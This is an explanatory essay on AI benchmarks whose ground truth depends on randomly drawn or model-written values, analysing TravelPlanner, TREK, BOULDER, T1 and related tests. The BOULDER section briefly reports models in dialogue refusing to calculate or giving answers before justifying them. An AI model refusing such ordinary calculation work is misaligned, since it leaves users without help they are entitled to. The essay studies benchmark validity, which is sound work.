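# Benchmarks with invented answers: random attributes and tables written by language models as ground truth

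## How invented values enter a benchmark's answer key

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability that can't be observed directly. In GSM8K, one of their examples, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that differs from the stored one. The stored answers, or the database and rules from which a program computes them, are the benchmark's ground truth, or answer key.

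In many benchmarks, part of the data treated as ground truth is something nobody observed or measured. The makers filled in prices, times, ratings or availability with invented values from a random-number generator, a formula or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% took at least some test items from a language model and that 81.3% graded at least partly by exact match. The first figure counts only model-written items, so it would miss a benchmark whose questions people wrote by hand about a table of random prices.

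### The database behind an agent

Invented values are especially common in tests of agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service for an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access it only through functions, such as those that look up an order or register a return, and each call gives back a record or an error message. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the agent's messages contain the required figures. The task scores zero unless both are true.

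In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both sums. The order record prices the bottle at $54.04, and the exchange would save $41.64. The answer key requires both figures and accepts the return as the only change to the database. Yao and colleagues drew their prices with Python's random-number package, so the bottle's random price determined both a figure in the key and the correct action. At a price of $40, the correct action would have been the exchange.

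### Why makers invent values

Public datasets often lack a field that the task needs. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needed fares for real flights and made them up based on the distance flown. In other cases the real data exists but its owners will not share it. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company's records because researchers rarely get access to corporate databases. For privacy reasons, *OFFICEBENCH* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a test of office work, synthesises the emails, calendars and documents that its agents handle.

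Web data also changes over time. A hotel price that was right when the benchmark maker wrote the question may be wrong by the time an agent answers it, so Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise makers to freeze the environment at release. A frozen copy of real listings would solve that problem, but Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK* that it raises questions of copyright and privacy. Their travel-planning benchmark uses real cities and airports but invented records for everything an agent can book, 212,530 in all.

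The last common motive is fear that models have memorised the answers, which they cannot have done with newly invented values. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions intended to be unanswerable without the accompanying texts. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model from Meta, scored over 26% on them without the texts (on F1, a measure of word overlap with the stored answer).

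### Four ways of making a value

The simplest method is a random draw. Wang and colleagues made a class's exam results by having ChatGPT list common student names and a script give each student a random score between 0 and 100. A more careful method is to draw from a distribution. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where software agents buy meals and building work from other agents. They gave every item a mean price and a standard deviation and used these to draw each business's price. The range or mean is also invented, and it usually matters more than any single draw.

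A formula computes one field from others. Qi and colleagues, for example, set the duration of each flight to fit the distance between its airports. Formulas help make a dataset internally consistent, meaning that its values agree with each other. The arrival time will fit the departure time and the route. The result can still be false, because a duration computed from distance may not match any published timetable.

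In model filling, a language model writes the missing detail from memory, with no source to copy from. The risk depends on the subject. ChatGPT cannot get a fictional student's name wrong, but a real restaurant has actual opening hours, and a model that does not know them can easily produce plausible ones. Software can catch some errors. *E-Bench* (2026), another test of tool-using agents, let a model insert records only through tools, so that the database rejects duplicate identifiers and links to records that do not exist. These checks stop a song from being linked to a missing album, but they do not catch a wrong release date.

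In the fourth method, a model receives a picture of a table, a chart or a page and writes a table from it. If the table is a transcript, anyone can check it against the picture. But if the model took only the layout or topic from the picture, the figures have no source, and the method amounts to model filling with a visual prompt.

Real projects mix these methods, but describing data as "generated with a language model" obscures this. GPT-4 wrote most of the code that fills τ-bench's database, but the code sampled the prices. The errors differ depending on whether a model writes the values itself or writes the code that generates them.

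### One hotel price, from record to grade

TREK's published rules let a reader trace one invented hotel price through to the cost of the cheapest valid trip. Each hotel record stores one nightly price for a room for two. Suppose the script has set it at $120 (the rules are those of Qi and colleagues, but the dollar figures here are illustrative). Four travellers staying three nights need two rooms, which comes to $720. If flights, car and tickets add $1,280 and no acceptable plan is cheaper, the cheapest valid trip costs $2,000.

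The price is then used to set the budget in the question. For a task with a tight budget, a script multiplies the lowest cost by a random factor between 1.02 and 1.10. With a factor of 1.05, a lowest cost of $2,000 becomes a budget of $2,100, and the agent is asked to plan a three-night trip for four people within that budget. It searches the hotels, sees their prices and submits a plan.

The scorer calculates the plan's cost from the database. A plan within budget scores 1 on the budget check, and one that overspends by a fraction *x* of the budget scores about e^(−4*x*), so a plan 25% over budget scores 0.37. The headline measure counts a task as passed only if every applicable check scores 1. An agent that books a second hotel at $150 a night spends $2,180, which is 3.8% over budget, so it scores 0.86 on the budget check and fails the task.

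If the script sets the first hotel's price at $160 instead, the $150 hotel becomes the cheapest choice. The cheapest trip then costs $2,180, and the same factor of 1.05 gives a budget of $2,289. The plan that failed before now passes unchanged. Both verdicts are fair, because in each version the agent could read the budget and look up the prices. But the result changed only because the script invented a different price for the first hotel.

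### Three faults

An answer is arbitrary when it is correct only because of how a random draw or a model's output happened to turn out, as with the water bottle and the $150 hotel. Arbitrariness alone need not spoil a test, for the reason just given. But another draw would have produced another key, so a score over a few dozen questions depends partly on which draw was used, and this effect can't be detected by repeating the run on the same data.

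An answer is wrong only when it contradicts something outside the database that it is supposed to report, whether that is the world or a source image. TREK's hotels have no true price, so $120 is not an error. A false closing time for a real museum is an error, and so is a 1 that the model transcribed from an image showing a 7.

Copying errors compound when an answer depends on several cells. Suppose a model copies a table from an image and gets 95% of the cells right, and a question asks for the sum of four cells. The key is right only if all four cells are, and if errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.95^4, or about 81%. For a sum of ten cells, it falls to 60%. With 99% accuracy per cell, the chance for four cells rises to 96%.

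Independence is an assumption, and real errors tend to cluster, as when a model shifts a whole column by one row. Clustering leaves more answers correct. If errors always occurred together, 95% of the four-cell keys would be right, and if they never shared a question, 80% would be, so the independent case is close to the worst one. Errors are also less likely to change the answer to some questions than to change a sum. Misreading $310 as $301 does not change which hotel is cheapest if another costs $90. Where every cell counts, a system that reads the image perfectly will score about 81%, and a system that misreads it in the same way as the table's author will score higher.

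The remaining fault is that a system can guess the answer from a generator artefact, a regularity left in the data by the process that made it. If exam scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, for example, the average of a class of thirty will be close to 50, with a standard deviation of about 5. If a question asked whether the class averaged above 70, "no" would almost always be correct, and a system could answer without opening the file. The value in the answer key may be correct and undisputed, but the system's benchmark score is worthless because it no longer depends on the skill under test.

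### When an invented value does no harm

Much of this is tolerable because of closed-world grading, which checks an answer only against the benchmark's own database, whether or not that database matches reality. In TREK, a plan fails the whole task if it names a hotel that the database does not list in that city, even if the hotel exists there and has rooms free. However, the agent can find every fact its grade depends on. Searching, filtering, adding up costs and keeping to a budget take the same skill whether a room is listed at $120 a night or $160, so an invented price does little harm to a test of those skills. Qi and colleagues claim only that their data is controlled, and they warn users not to treat its prices or availability as real travel information.

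This protection no longer holds when a benchmark is presented as realistic. Its construct validity then matters, meaning how well its score measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review offered any evidence of construct validity. Real data has patterns that independently drawn random values lack. In the hotel data behind *COMPASS* (2025), a travel benchmark, average prices rise sharply from Friday to Sunday as rooms run short. An agent that has learned to try midweek dates first gains no advantage in a database of independent random prices, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it would book real hotels.

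A benchmark can also use unrealistic values deliberately. *PriceBench* (2026) measures how much price, quality and brand affect booking agents' choices, using real hotel listings with randomly drawn prices and review fields. Better hotels usually cost more, so real prices make it hard to tell whether an agent paid for quality or ignored the price. Random prices remove that correlation, so these explanations can be told apart. Whether random prices damage construct validity therefore depends on what the benchmark's maker says the score means.

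Invented values in a database also cause trouble when they contradict true information in a model's memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first established which answers each model gave consistently, then gave it passages that agreed with those answers or contradicted them. Contradiction hardly affected copying out a sentence, but it made every model worse at drawing inferences from the passage, despite instructions to rely on the passage alone. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of December 2025, scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. These passages were in the prompt, and newer models may do better, but *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes the same conflict between a model's memory and what a tool returns. Reading a false price off a record is probably safe, but planning an afternoon around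 a false closing time for a famous museum is closer to the inference task, on which the models did worse.

Real names trigger such memories. Gu and colleagues built two versions of a document collection, identical except that the second replaces every name. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Models did better with the real names, and letting them consult the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. If familiar names help when the facts are true, they would probably hurt when a benchmark invents the facts. This evidence suggests that attaching invented attributes to real names is worse than inventing both.

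Finally, an invented value does harm when it decides between answers that are otherwise equally good. In *Magentic Marketplace*, several businesses may offer everything a customer asked for, and the best choice is then whichever was randomly given the lowest price. Bansal and colleagues limit the harm by using a metric that subtracts the price paid from the value of a satisfied request, so an agent that picks a meal that costs 20 cents more loses only 20 cents. Under exact match, it would score zero. The harm is worse if the question asks only for a suitable restaurant, without mentioning price, and the key holds a single name, because the agent cannot know which random number decided the answer.

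## TravelPlanner: real names with random prices, cities and rules

In TravelPlanner, an agent plans a trip of three, five or seven days in the United States. The benchmark is a large and well-documented example of random filling, which means supplying missing attributes by random draws. Each of its 1,225 requests gives a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget, and the harder ones also include preferences such as Italian food or a room that allows pets. Xie and colleagues picked the cities and dates at random and had GPT-4 phrase the requests. Twenty graduate students then wrote a plan for every request, and a plan counted only if it met all of the benchmark's constraints. Of the requests, 45 are for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

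The agent has search tools for a fixed database of about 3.9 million records, 99% of them flights. A program checks the finished plan against up to 13 constraints. Five come from the request: budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. Xie and colleagues regard the other eight as common sense. For example, the traveller may not eat at the same restaurant twice and must stay in each lodging for at least its minimum number of nights. Grading is closed-world, so everything in the plan must appear in the database. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies to it, but many different plans can pass for the same request.

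### Which fields are true

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues describe where each kind of record came from and what they added to it.

| Records | Number | Collected | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 3,827,361 | Cities, dates, times and distances, from US flight records for March 2022 | Price: distance times a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Road routes | 17,603 | Distance and driving time, from Google | Cost: distance times a fixed rate |
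| Restaurants | 9,552 | Name and average cost, from a Zomato dataset | City and cuisine, at random |
| Lodgings | 5,064 | Name, room type, price, minimum nights, rating and maximum occupancy, from an Airbnb dataset | City and house rules, at random |
| Attractions | 5,303 | Name, address, phone number, website and coordinates, from Google Places | Nothing |

The data mixes true and invented fields, and the agent cannot tell which are which. If it relies on prior knowledge of Charlotte, it will be right about the museums but wrong about the restaurants.

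The database covers 312 cities, with an average of about 31 restaurants and 16 lodgings each. With so few options, the random assignment also affects which requests can be met. For example, chance determines whether a small town has an entire flat that sleeps five and allows pets. Only the annotators' plans guarantee that each request has a solution.

The random cuisines can clash with the restaurants' names. Zomato is a restaurant guide that began in India, and many of the names are Indian. In one reference plan, five people touring Colorado want Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food. They eat at places such as Punjab Da Pind, Shri Durga Dosa Corner and Emperor's Lounge - The Taj Mahal Hotel, which TravelPlanner puts in the small town of Alamosa. No restaurant name in the plan suggests Mexican or Italian cooking, but the plan met every constraint, so at least some of the restaurants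 must carry those labels. An agent that chose by name would probably fail this request, while one that read the cuisine field could pass. The request is a poor test of choosing a restaurant but a fair test of reading records, and the random labels help with the latter because an agent can't guess them from the names.

### How a random fare can decide the result

A 1,000-mile flight in TravelPlanner costs between $200 and $500, so two people flying that distance each way pay between $800 and $2,000 for their four tickets. If their budget is $1,500, the same plan can pass or fail depending on the prices drawn. If the outbound and return prices are drawn independently and every value in the range is equally likely, the fares alone exceed the budget in about 35% of draws. If the room and meals add $400, the whole trip fits the budget in one draw out of eight.

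This assumes one flight in each direction. When there are several, the agent can take the cheapest, and the lowest of *n* factors averages 0.2 + 0.3/(*n* + 1). This average is 0.35 for one flight and 0.25 for five, so an unlucky draw matters less when there are more flights to choose from.

Some routes have only one flight. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a planner for this benchmark in which one agent divides a trip into days and others plan the days in parallel. In one published run, the planner found only one flight from St. Petersburg, Florida, to Rockford, Illinois, on the requested date. It cost $474, and the traveller's budget for the whole trip was $1,700. The cities are about 1,050 miles apart, so another random draw could have set the fare anywhere from about $210 to $525.

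### The disputed cost of driving

The cost of driving follows a fixed rate instead of a random fare, but the published rates differ. Xie and colleagues say they multiplied the distance by 1 for self-driving and by 0.15 for a taxi. Bui and colleagues, who scored their system with the official evaluation program, give $0.05 per kilometre for self-driving and $1 for a taxi.

The Colorado reference plan shows that self-driving costs $0.05 per kilometre. It lists $106 for 2,132 km and $19 for 397 km, which match that rate with the cents dropped. The factor of 1 in the appendix therefore probably applies to taxis. The factor of 0.15 matches neither rate that Bui and colleagues give.

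The discrepancy changes which way of travelling is cheapest. At $0.05 per kilometre, driving costs about 8 cents a mile for the whole car, while the lowest possible random fare for a flight is 20 cents a mile per person. The couple travelling 1,000 miles each way could drive there and back for $160. At $1 per kilometre, the same drive would cost about $3,200, more than the most expensive flights.

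The low rate is an artefact of the generator, since an agent can stay within budget by driving whenever possible. Some requests rule out self-driving, and the road table covers fewer than half of the possible pairs of cities. None of the 13 constraints limits driving time. In the Colorado plan, the travellers leave Indianapolis, drive for 19 hours and 21 minutes and have dinner in Grand Junction the same day. A human annotator wrote that plan, and it passed every check.

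### Budgets set from human plans

In TravelPlanner, the budget depends on the fares, although the $1,500 example treats the two as independent. Xie and colleagues first set budgets by rules of thumb. Because those budgets might have been too generous, they reset each one using the cost of the annotator's plan after it was written. If the script had drawn higher fares, the annotator's plan would have cost more and the budget would have been higher too.

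This is a good reply for any cost the two plans share. Suppose the agent's plan costs *F* + *a* and the annotator's costs *F* + *h*, where *F* is the fare for a flight they both take. If the budget equals the annotator's total, the agent passes when *a* is no greater than *h*, whatever the fare. Everyone who flies to Rockford takes the same flight, so its price cannot separate a good plan from a bad one. The recalibration therefore works well on routes with a single flight, where the randomly drawn price would otherwise have mattered most.

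It has less effect when the agent's plan differs from the annotator's. The annotator may have flown where the agent drives, or taken a different flight with a lower random price factor. Requests for five or seven days usually name only a state, so the agent and the annotator may also choose different cities, each with its own fares and random set of lodgings. The budget also depends on how thrifty the annotator was. TREK's budgets, by contrast, start from the cheapest valid trip. TravelPlanner's annotators earned an average of $0.80 for a plan that took about 12 minutes, and they had no evident reason to keep looking for a cheaper one.

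Many plans fail by so little that a different random draw could have made them pass. Bui and colleagues attribute 201 of their system's failures to overspending, and those plans cost 107.4% of the budget on average. On a $2,000 budget, that is $148 too much. Drawing a factor of 0.30 instead of 0.45 for one 1,000-mile ticket would save $150.

The effect on a whole score should be much smaller, because new passes and new failures would partly offset each other. If the draws for different requests were independent, a score near 50% would vary between draws with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points on the 1,000 test requests and 3.7 points on the 180 validation requests. All requests use the same database, so independence is only an approximation. Redrawing the fares and collecting new human plans would show the actual variation, but Xie and colleagues report no such test.

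### Altered data as a defence against memory

Xie and colleagues also justify their changes to the data by citing contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on a benchmark's content. They added, deleted and altered values in public data, and they write that this way they "effectively avoid the problem of data contamination".

That was true of the altered fields on the day of release. The flight times and attractions are unaltered, but remembering them would not help much with a budget or a house rule. The protection wears off, however, because the database has been public since 2024 and a model can memorise a random value as easily as a true one. The benchmark also allows developers to train agents on the database directly. Bui and colleagues trained their system for 100 passes over the 45 training requests, with the same search tools as in the test.

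Contamination is also no reason for TravelPlanner to keep the real names. Replacing them, as Gu and colleagues did, would have made an agent's knowledge useless instead of misleading.

### A room in Bushwick, in Charlotte

To show the required format, Xie and colleagues included a sample plan for a visit to Charlotte, North Carolina, in the benchmark's planning prompt. The traveller sees the Charlotte Museum of History and the Mint Museum, which are both in Charlotte, but sleeps in "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!", and Bushwick is a neighbourhood of Brooklyn, New York City. Other published plans place an Upper West Side room in Grand Junction and a "Sunny Chelsea Studio" in Alamosa.

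*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the oddity to TravelPlanner taking lodgings in New York and spreading them over 312 cities without changing their names.

The prompt requires the agent to take all its information from the data and to make every detail agree with common sense. It cannot fully do both for the room in Bushwick. A human travel agent who booked a room in Bushwick for a client visiting Charlotte would have made a serious mistake, but the grading follows the data, so the agent does best if it ignores the name. An agent that distrusts the room can book another and still pass, though it gives up a valid option and has to spend more if the room was the cheapest.

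Real-world knowledge can mislead researchers too. Bui and colleagues say a planner on a tight budget should avoid New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles because they are expensive. Their full system chose these cities in 8.3% of such cases, against 41.2% for a version without the coordinating agent, and they take this as a sign that it had learned about costs. But a script assigned TravelPlanner's lodgings and restaurants to cities at random, so rooms and meals in New York should cost about the same, on average, as in Alamosa. With only 16 or so lodgings per city, some cities will have more expensive rooms by chance, but there is no reason to expect those three to be among them. Avoiding a far-off city can still save money on flights, because fares do depend on distance.

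### Williamsburg in Austin

*HiMAP-Travel* also contains the most direct attempt to measure how these names affect an agent. Bui and colleagues sorted 637 failed plans by cause and classed 41 (6.4%) as geographic inconsistencies. In 78% of the 41, the problem was a lodging with a misleading name, such as "Spacious Williamsburg 1BR", which the database lists in Austin, Texas, although Williamsburg is in Brooklyn. They suggest that the names came from web-scraped sources, where owners chose them for branding rather than to give the true location.

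The appendix to TravelPlanner supports a simpler explanation. Owners in New York probably named their flats accurately, and Xie and colleagues then assigned the flats to random cities. This is an inference, because Bui and colleagues do not mention the random assignment and nobody has traced the 41 records back to the Airbnb file. The explanation fits most of the evidence better than branding, since an owner in Austin has little to gain from advertising a flat as being in Brooklyn.

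Bui and colleagues report that 45% of the geographic failures involved names from New York, 18% from San Francisco and 15% from Chicago. But if all the lodgings came from New York, almost none of the names should be from San Francisco or Chicago. Perhaps the classification was wrong for names that several cities share, or perhaps the Airbnb file also included lodgings outside New York.

It is also doubtful that the names caused the failures. According to Bui and colleagues, the evaluation program compares the city in the plan with the city in the record. A plan that books the Williamsburg flat in Austin should pass that check, and their own table of the case lists both nights as valid. If many lodgings have New York names, many successful plans must contain them too. Without the rate among successful plans, we cannot tell from the 78% whether the names did any harm.

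The counts are uncertain too. A pass rate of 52.65% on 1,000 requests leaves about 473 failures, but Bui and colleagues use both 473 and 637 without explaining the difference. Even if the reported counts are right, misleading names account for about 32 of the 637 failures, or 5%. Removing those failures would raise the system's pass rate by only two or three points. A small effect is plausible, because choosing a room from a list is close to copying, and Sun and colleagues found that information contradicting what a model knows hurts copying far less than inference.

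### What the scores measure

When TravelPlanner appeared in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the test requests, and the other four models passed none. GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4% when it was given all the necessary information in advance. The invented values had little to do with these results. Xie and colleagues describe agents that searched for flights in the wrong year, repeated calls that had already failed, or used the same flight number for both directions, and these mistakes would also have occurred with real prices.

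Scores have since risen sharply. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites two methods from 2024. One paired a language model with external programs that checked its plans, and reached 20.6%. The other combined a model with algorithmic planning and reached 97%. Shen and colleagues think the second method effectively met the challenge, but Chaudhuri and colleagues object that both methods made the task easier by leaving out key constraints.

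In March 2026, Bui and colleagues reported 52.65% on the test set under the official evaluation. Their closest comparison, a system with the same model and training that plans the days in sequence, scored 43.98%. Luck in the fares is unlikely to explain a gap of almost nine points. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, so their result gives little evidence of how well the strongest current models could do.

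The 97% result also bears on construct validity, even if the missing constraints inflated it. An algorithm that searches for a combination of flights, rooms and meals treats them as rows in a table, so the real location of Bushwick has no effect on its search. Its high score suggests that TravelPlanner measures how well a system finds and combines records under constraints. Random prices and cities do little harm to that measurement, but they undermine Xie and colleagues' claim that the benchmark tests "real-world planning".

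### What later benchmarks replaced and kept

Three later benchmarks list lodgings and restaurants in their real cities. Chaudhuri and colleagues scraped restaurants and attractions from TripAdvisor and lodgings from Airbnb for 140 US cities, and added concerts, sports events and public transport stops. Shen and colleagues collected data on 89,224 hotels and 422,120 restaurants in 40 Chinese cities, along with nearly 4,000 itineraries from online travel agencies. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives agents web pages instead of a clean database. The agents work from a fixed snapshot of 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States.

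One of the three, TripCraft, presumably kept TravelPlanner's random fares, which are distance times a random factor. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe TripCraft as built "entirely from real-world data sources", but they reused TravelPlanner's flight table and mention no new prices. The timetable is real but dates from March 2022, and they changed its dates to November 2024 to match their events. Their restaurant prices are also estimates. TripAdvisor shows only dollar signs, which they converted into sums with an index of restaurant prices in each city. TripCraft's own sample plan for Charlotte still includes the room in Bushwick, now with a "Bushwick Stop" 100 metres away.

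TripTailor, by Shen and colleagues, and VeriTrip, by Xu and colleagues, use collected transport data instead. TripTailor has timetables and ticket prices for 28,832 trains and 15,110 flights. VeriTrip's flight and hotel prices were collected from Ctrip, a Chinese booking site, in autumn 2025. TripTailor's questions are still partly random, because Shen and colleagues gave each real itinerary a random departure city and date and then fitted suitable trains or flights to it. This changes which trip the user asks for but does not falsify any hotel or train data.

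Collected data has gaps, and the benchmarks deal with them differently. In TravelPlanner's data, Bui and colleagues found 142 records with a price of $0, which look like missing prices stored as zeros. A program that adds up costs will treat such a room as free, and an agent looking for the cheapest option will tend to choose it. Chaudhuri and colleagues removed some incomplete records and filled others with default values. They also dropped minimum stays because their scraper did not supply them. Shen and colleagues excluded every hotel and restaurant without a price, category or rating. That keeps invented values out, though it probably favours places that are well documented online.

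In VeriTrip, the main risk is that an answer is wrong, rather than arbitrary. Xu and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-Max to extract facts from the documents into a hidden answer key, and human annotators then compared every entry with its source. Two other models also extracted the same fields from 1,000 documents, and on numbers each agreed with the key at least 96.8% of the time. The human check is the stronger safeguard, because models may agree on a wrong entry if they misread a page in the same way.

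Xu and colleagues also loosened the budget check. The version they print accepts a plan that costs up to one and a half times the stated budget. The couple with $1,500 could then spend $2,250, and the randomly drawn fares alone would never put them over that limit. But letting a traveller overspend by half makes the check a weak test of budgeting.

Real data also lets agents answer from memory, which altered values were meant to prevent. An agent gains nothing in TravelPlanner by naming a real restaurant it remembers in Charlotte, but in VeriTrip it can get credit for remembering a museum's opening hours without looking them up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of the pages in training. To make memory less useful, they identify destinations by cropped photographs and leave outdated and conflicting claims in the documents. They also say their results do not extend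 to live booking, where prices change and rooms sell out.

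## BOULDER, T1 and SemBench: random values drawn under rules

TravelPlanner's script assigned cities and cuisines without regard to the other fields in a record. A script can instead draw random values under constraints, for example by taking closing times only from hours later than any possible opening time. It can also draw one field and derive another from it. BOULDER, T1 and SemBench use rules like these, which prevent some faults of random filling but not others.

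### Opening hours and trains for Cambridge

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tests whether language models reason worse in the middle of a customer conversation than when given the same problem on its own. Its benchmark, BOULDER, has eight travel tasks set in Cambridge, England. The records come from MultiWOZ, a 2018 dataset of travel-booking conversations whose database covers restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains. Kartáč and colleagues kept the venues' names and locations but added three kinds of random values.

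The first is opening hours. For each restaurant, a script picks an opening time between 9:00 and 12:30 and a closing time between 18:00 and 23:00, both in half-hour steps, so each restaurant is open for at least five and a half hours on the days it opens. The script also closes the restaurant on Sundays, Mondays, both or neither.

The second is timetables. MultiWOZ's trains run at very regular intervals, which would make a question about their frequency too easy. Kartáč and colleagues therefore simulated two operators on the same route and varied the frequency by time of day.

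The third is fares, many of which were originally identical. The benchmark therefore adds random noise of about 10% to each and sets the first-class fare at 1.5 times the result. A £20 ticket usually ends up between £16 and £24. In TravelPlanner, by contrast, one flight can cost two and a half times as much as another on the same route.

A program then computes the answers. One of the published trains, from Broxbourne to Cambridge, costs £18.40 in standard class and £27.60 in first. In a sample question, four people travel together. Three want return tickets: one in standard class, one in first class with a 33% discount, and one in first class at full price. The fourth wants a single, presumably in standard class. The prompt states that a return costs exactly twice as much as a single. If the standard single fare is *p*, the total is

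2*p* + (3*p* × 0.67) + 3*p* + *p* = 8.01*p*,

or £147.38 for this train. If the noise had produced a fare of £20, the total would be £160.20. The model's work lies in finding the factor 8.01, which is the same for every fare. The answer is arbitrary, but the difficulty hardly depends on the draw.

### The same problem inside and outside a conversation

In the isolated version, the model gets the question and the records in a single prompt. In the dialogue version, it plays a travel assistant partway through a fixed conversation and must answer the customer's latest message. Earlier in the conversation, the customer has asked for trains, for example, and a tool has returned the same records.

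Kartáč and colleagues generated 100 problems for each task and gave both versions of each problem to eight models from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.94 over the eight tasks in isolation and 0.78 in dialogue. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, averaged 0.88 in isolation and 0.37 in dialogue. In a third version, the models could use at most two sentences, and their scores were often only slightly lower than in ordinary dialogue.

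Because the models replied in free text, another language model extracted the answer from each reply. People checked 5,760 of these extractions and found that 95% to 99% were accurate, depending on the task. Kartáč and colleagues corrected the scores for the extraction errors.

They also varied the set-up to find the cause. Adding earlier turns of conversation to the isolated version lowered scores. In the dialogue version, removing the tools often helped, and putting the customer's requests into a single message helped further. On the task of finding the distance between a hotel and a restaurant, Claude's score rose from 0.40 to 0.67 without tools, then to 0.95 with a single message. In dialogue, the models tended to reply briefly, and some gave an answer first and justified it afterwards, or refused to calculate.

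None of the models reasoned in a separate stage before replying, a step Kartáč and colleagues consider too slow and expensive for live conversation. The results therefore give little idea of how large the gap would be for the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether shared values cancel out

Both versions of a problem contain the same invented values, so a draw that makes the problem harder should lower both scores. The published scores support this. The table lists their averages over the eight models and shows which tasks depend on values that Kartáč and colleagues added.

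| Task | Added values behind the answer | Isolated | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total price of train tickets | Fares | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Average interval between trains | Timetable | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Restaurants open at a given time | Opening hours | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Total price of a hotel stay | None | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Last train to arrive before sunset | None | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Distance between two venues | None | 1.00 | 0.22 |
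| Whether one venue is north (or south, east, west) of another | None | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Shortest walking route | None | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The average gap is 0.22 on the three tasks with added values and 0.44 on the other five. The comparison is rough because the tasks use different metrics, but the added values did not create the gap.

They can still change the size of the gap, because models guess more often in dialogue and the generator determines how often a guess is right. Cohere's Command A tended to reply with typical intervals such as "every hour", even after listing departures that contradicted them. An answer that is *E* minutes off scores 1/(1 + *E*/5), so a guess of "every hour" scores 1 if the trains run hourly but 0.11 if they run every 19 minutes, as in one published problem. A model that calculates the interval would do well on both timetables, so the 19-minute one widens the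 gap.

The opening hours probably narrow the gap. One sample question asks which restaurants are open on a Wednesday for the whole time from 14:00 to 18:30. Every restaurant opens by 12:30 and none closes on Wednesdays, so only those that close at 18:00 fail, or one in eleven if all closing times are equally likely. The metric is precision, the share of listed restaurants that belong in the answer, so a model that listed every restaurant without reading the hours would score about 91%. A model also loses nothing by leaving out restaurants that are open. Guessing works less well for the times in other questions, but it may help explain why this task has the smallest gap.

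BOULDER also attaches invented hours to real restaurants. A model acting as a local guide may rely more on what it learned about them in training, in which case the invented hours would hurt its performance more in dialogue than in isolation. Renaming the restaurants, as Gu and colleagues did with their documents, would test this.

The random draws make the size of the gap on a single task less certain, but they do not undermine the finding that dialogue makes these models worse. Kartáč and colleagues report results for a single set of 800 problems. BOULDER's code can generate new problems and data, so anyone could redraw the values and measure how much the gap changes.

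### One flight in T1

*T1* (Chakraborty, Dashore and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to a much larger database. It contains 13,500 conversations in which a customer asks for flights, hotels, restaurants or attractions in the United States, and an agent writes Python code that calls search tools. The cities, neighbourhoods and airports are real. The airline and hotel names are invented, partly to stop models from relying on what they know about real ones. This avoids the false memories that TravelPlanner's real names can trigger.

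For each of the 480,410 flights, a script draws an airline, two airports and a departure time at random. It then computes the arrival time from the distance between the airports, at an average speed of 450 miles per hour. For example, a flight from Colorado Springs to San Antonio covers about 730 miles and takes 97 minutes, so if it departs at 14:10, it lands at 15:47. Because the distance, duration and times agree, an agent can search by any of them without getting contradictory answers.

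But the record still differs from a real timetable in several ways:

- San Antonio is an hour ahead of Colorado Springs, so the local arrival time would be 16:47. Chakraborty and colleagues do not mention time zones.
- Flights can have up to two layovers of one to six hours each, but the published rule uses only distance and speed. If the script follows it literally, a flight with a three-hour stop still lands after 97 minutes.
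- A constant 450 miles per hour leaves no time for taxiing or climbing. By this rule, a 100-mile flight takes 13 minutes.

The rules also don't require that an airline actually serves the route. The 128 airports give 16,256 possible routes, counting each direction separately. If all airports are equally likely, each route gets about 30 flights in the whole database, and two small airports would be as well connected as New York and Los Angeles. A departure at 3 a.m. may also be as likely as one at 9 a.m.

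The hotel attributes are related in a more useful way. Chakraborty and colleagues made each hotel's customer rating depend on its amenities and, apparently, its nightly price, although they do not give the formula. If the values had been drawn independently, many cheap hotels with few amenities would have been rated as highly as luxurious ones. Because the values are linked, a customer who wants a high rating and a low price has to compromise.

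Little of this affects the grade. Human annotators wrote reference code for each conversation template, and T1 compares the agent's code with it after every customer message. It checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right parameters, such as the city, date and budget, which come from the conversation. On flights, Llama 3.3 70B had F1 scores of 74 out of 100 for its choice of tools and 49 for parameters, and a false arrival time would not have changed either score.

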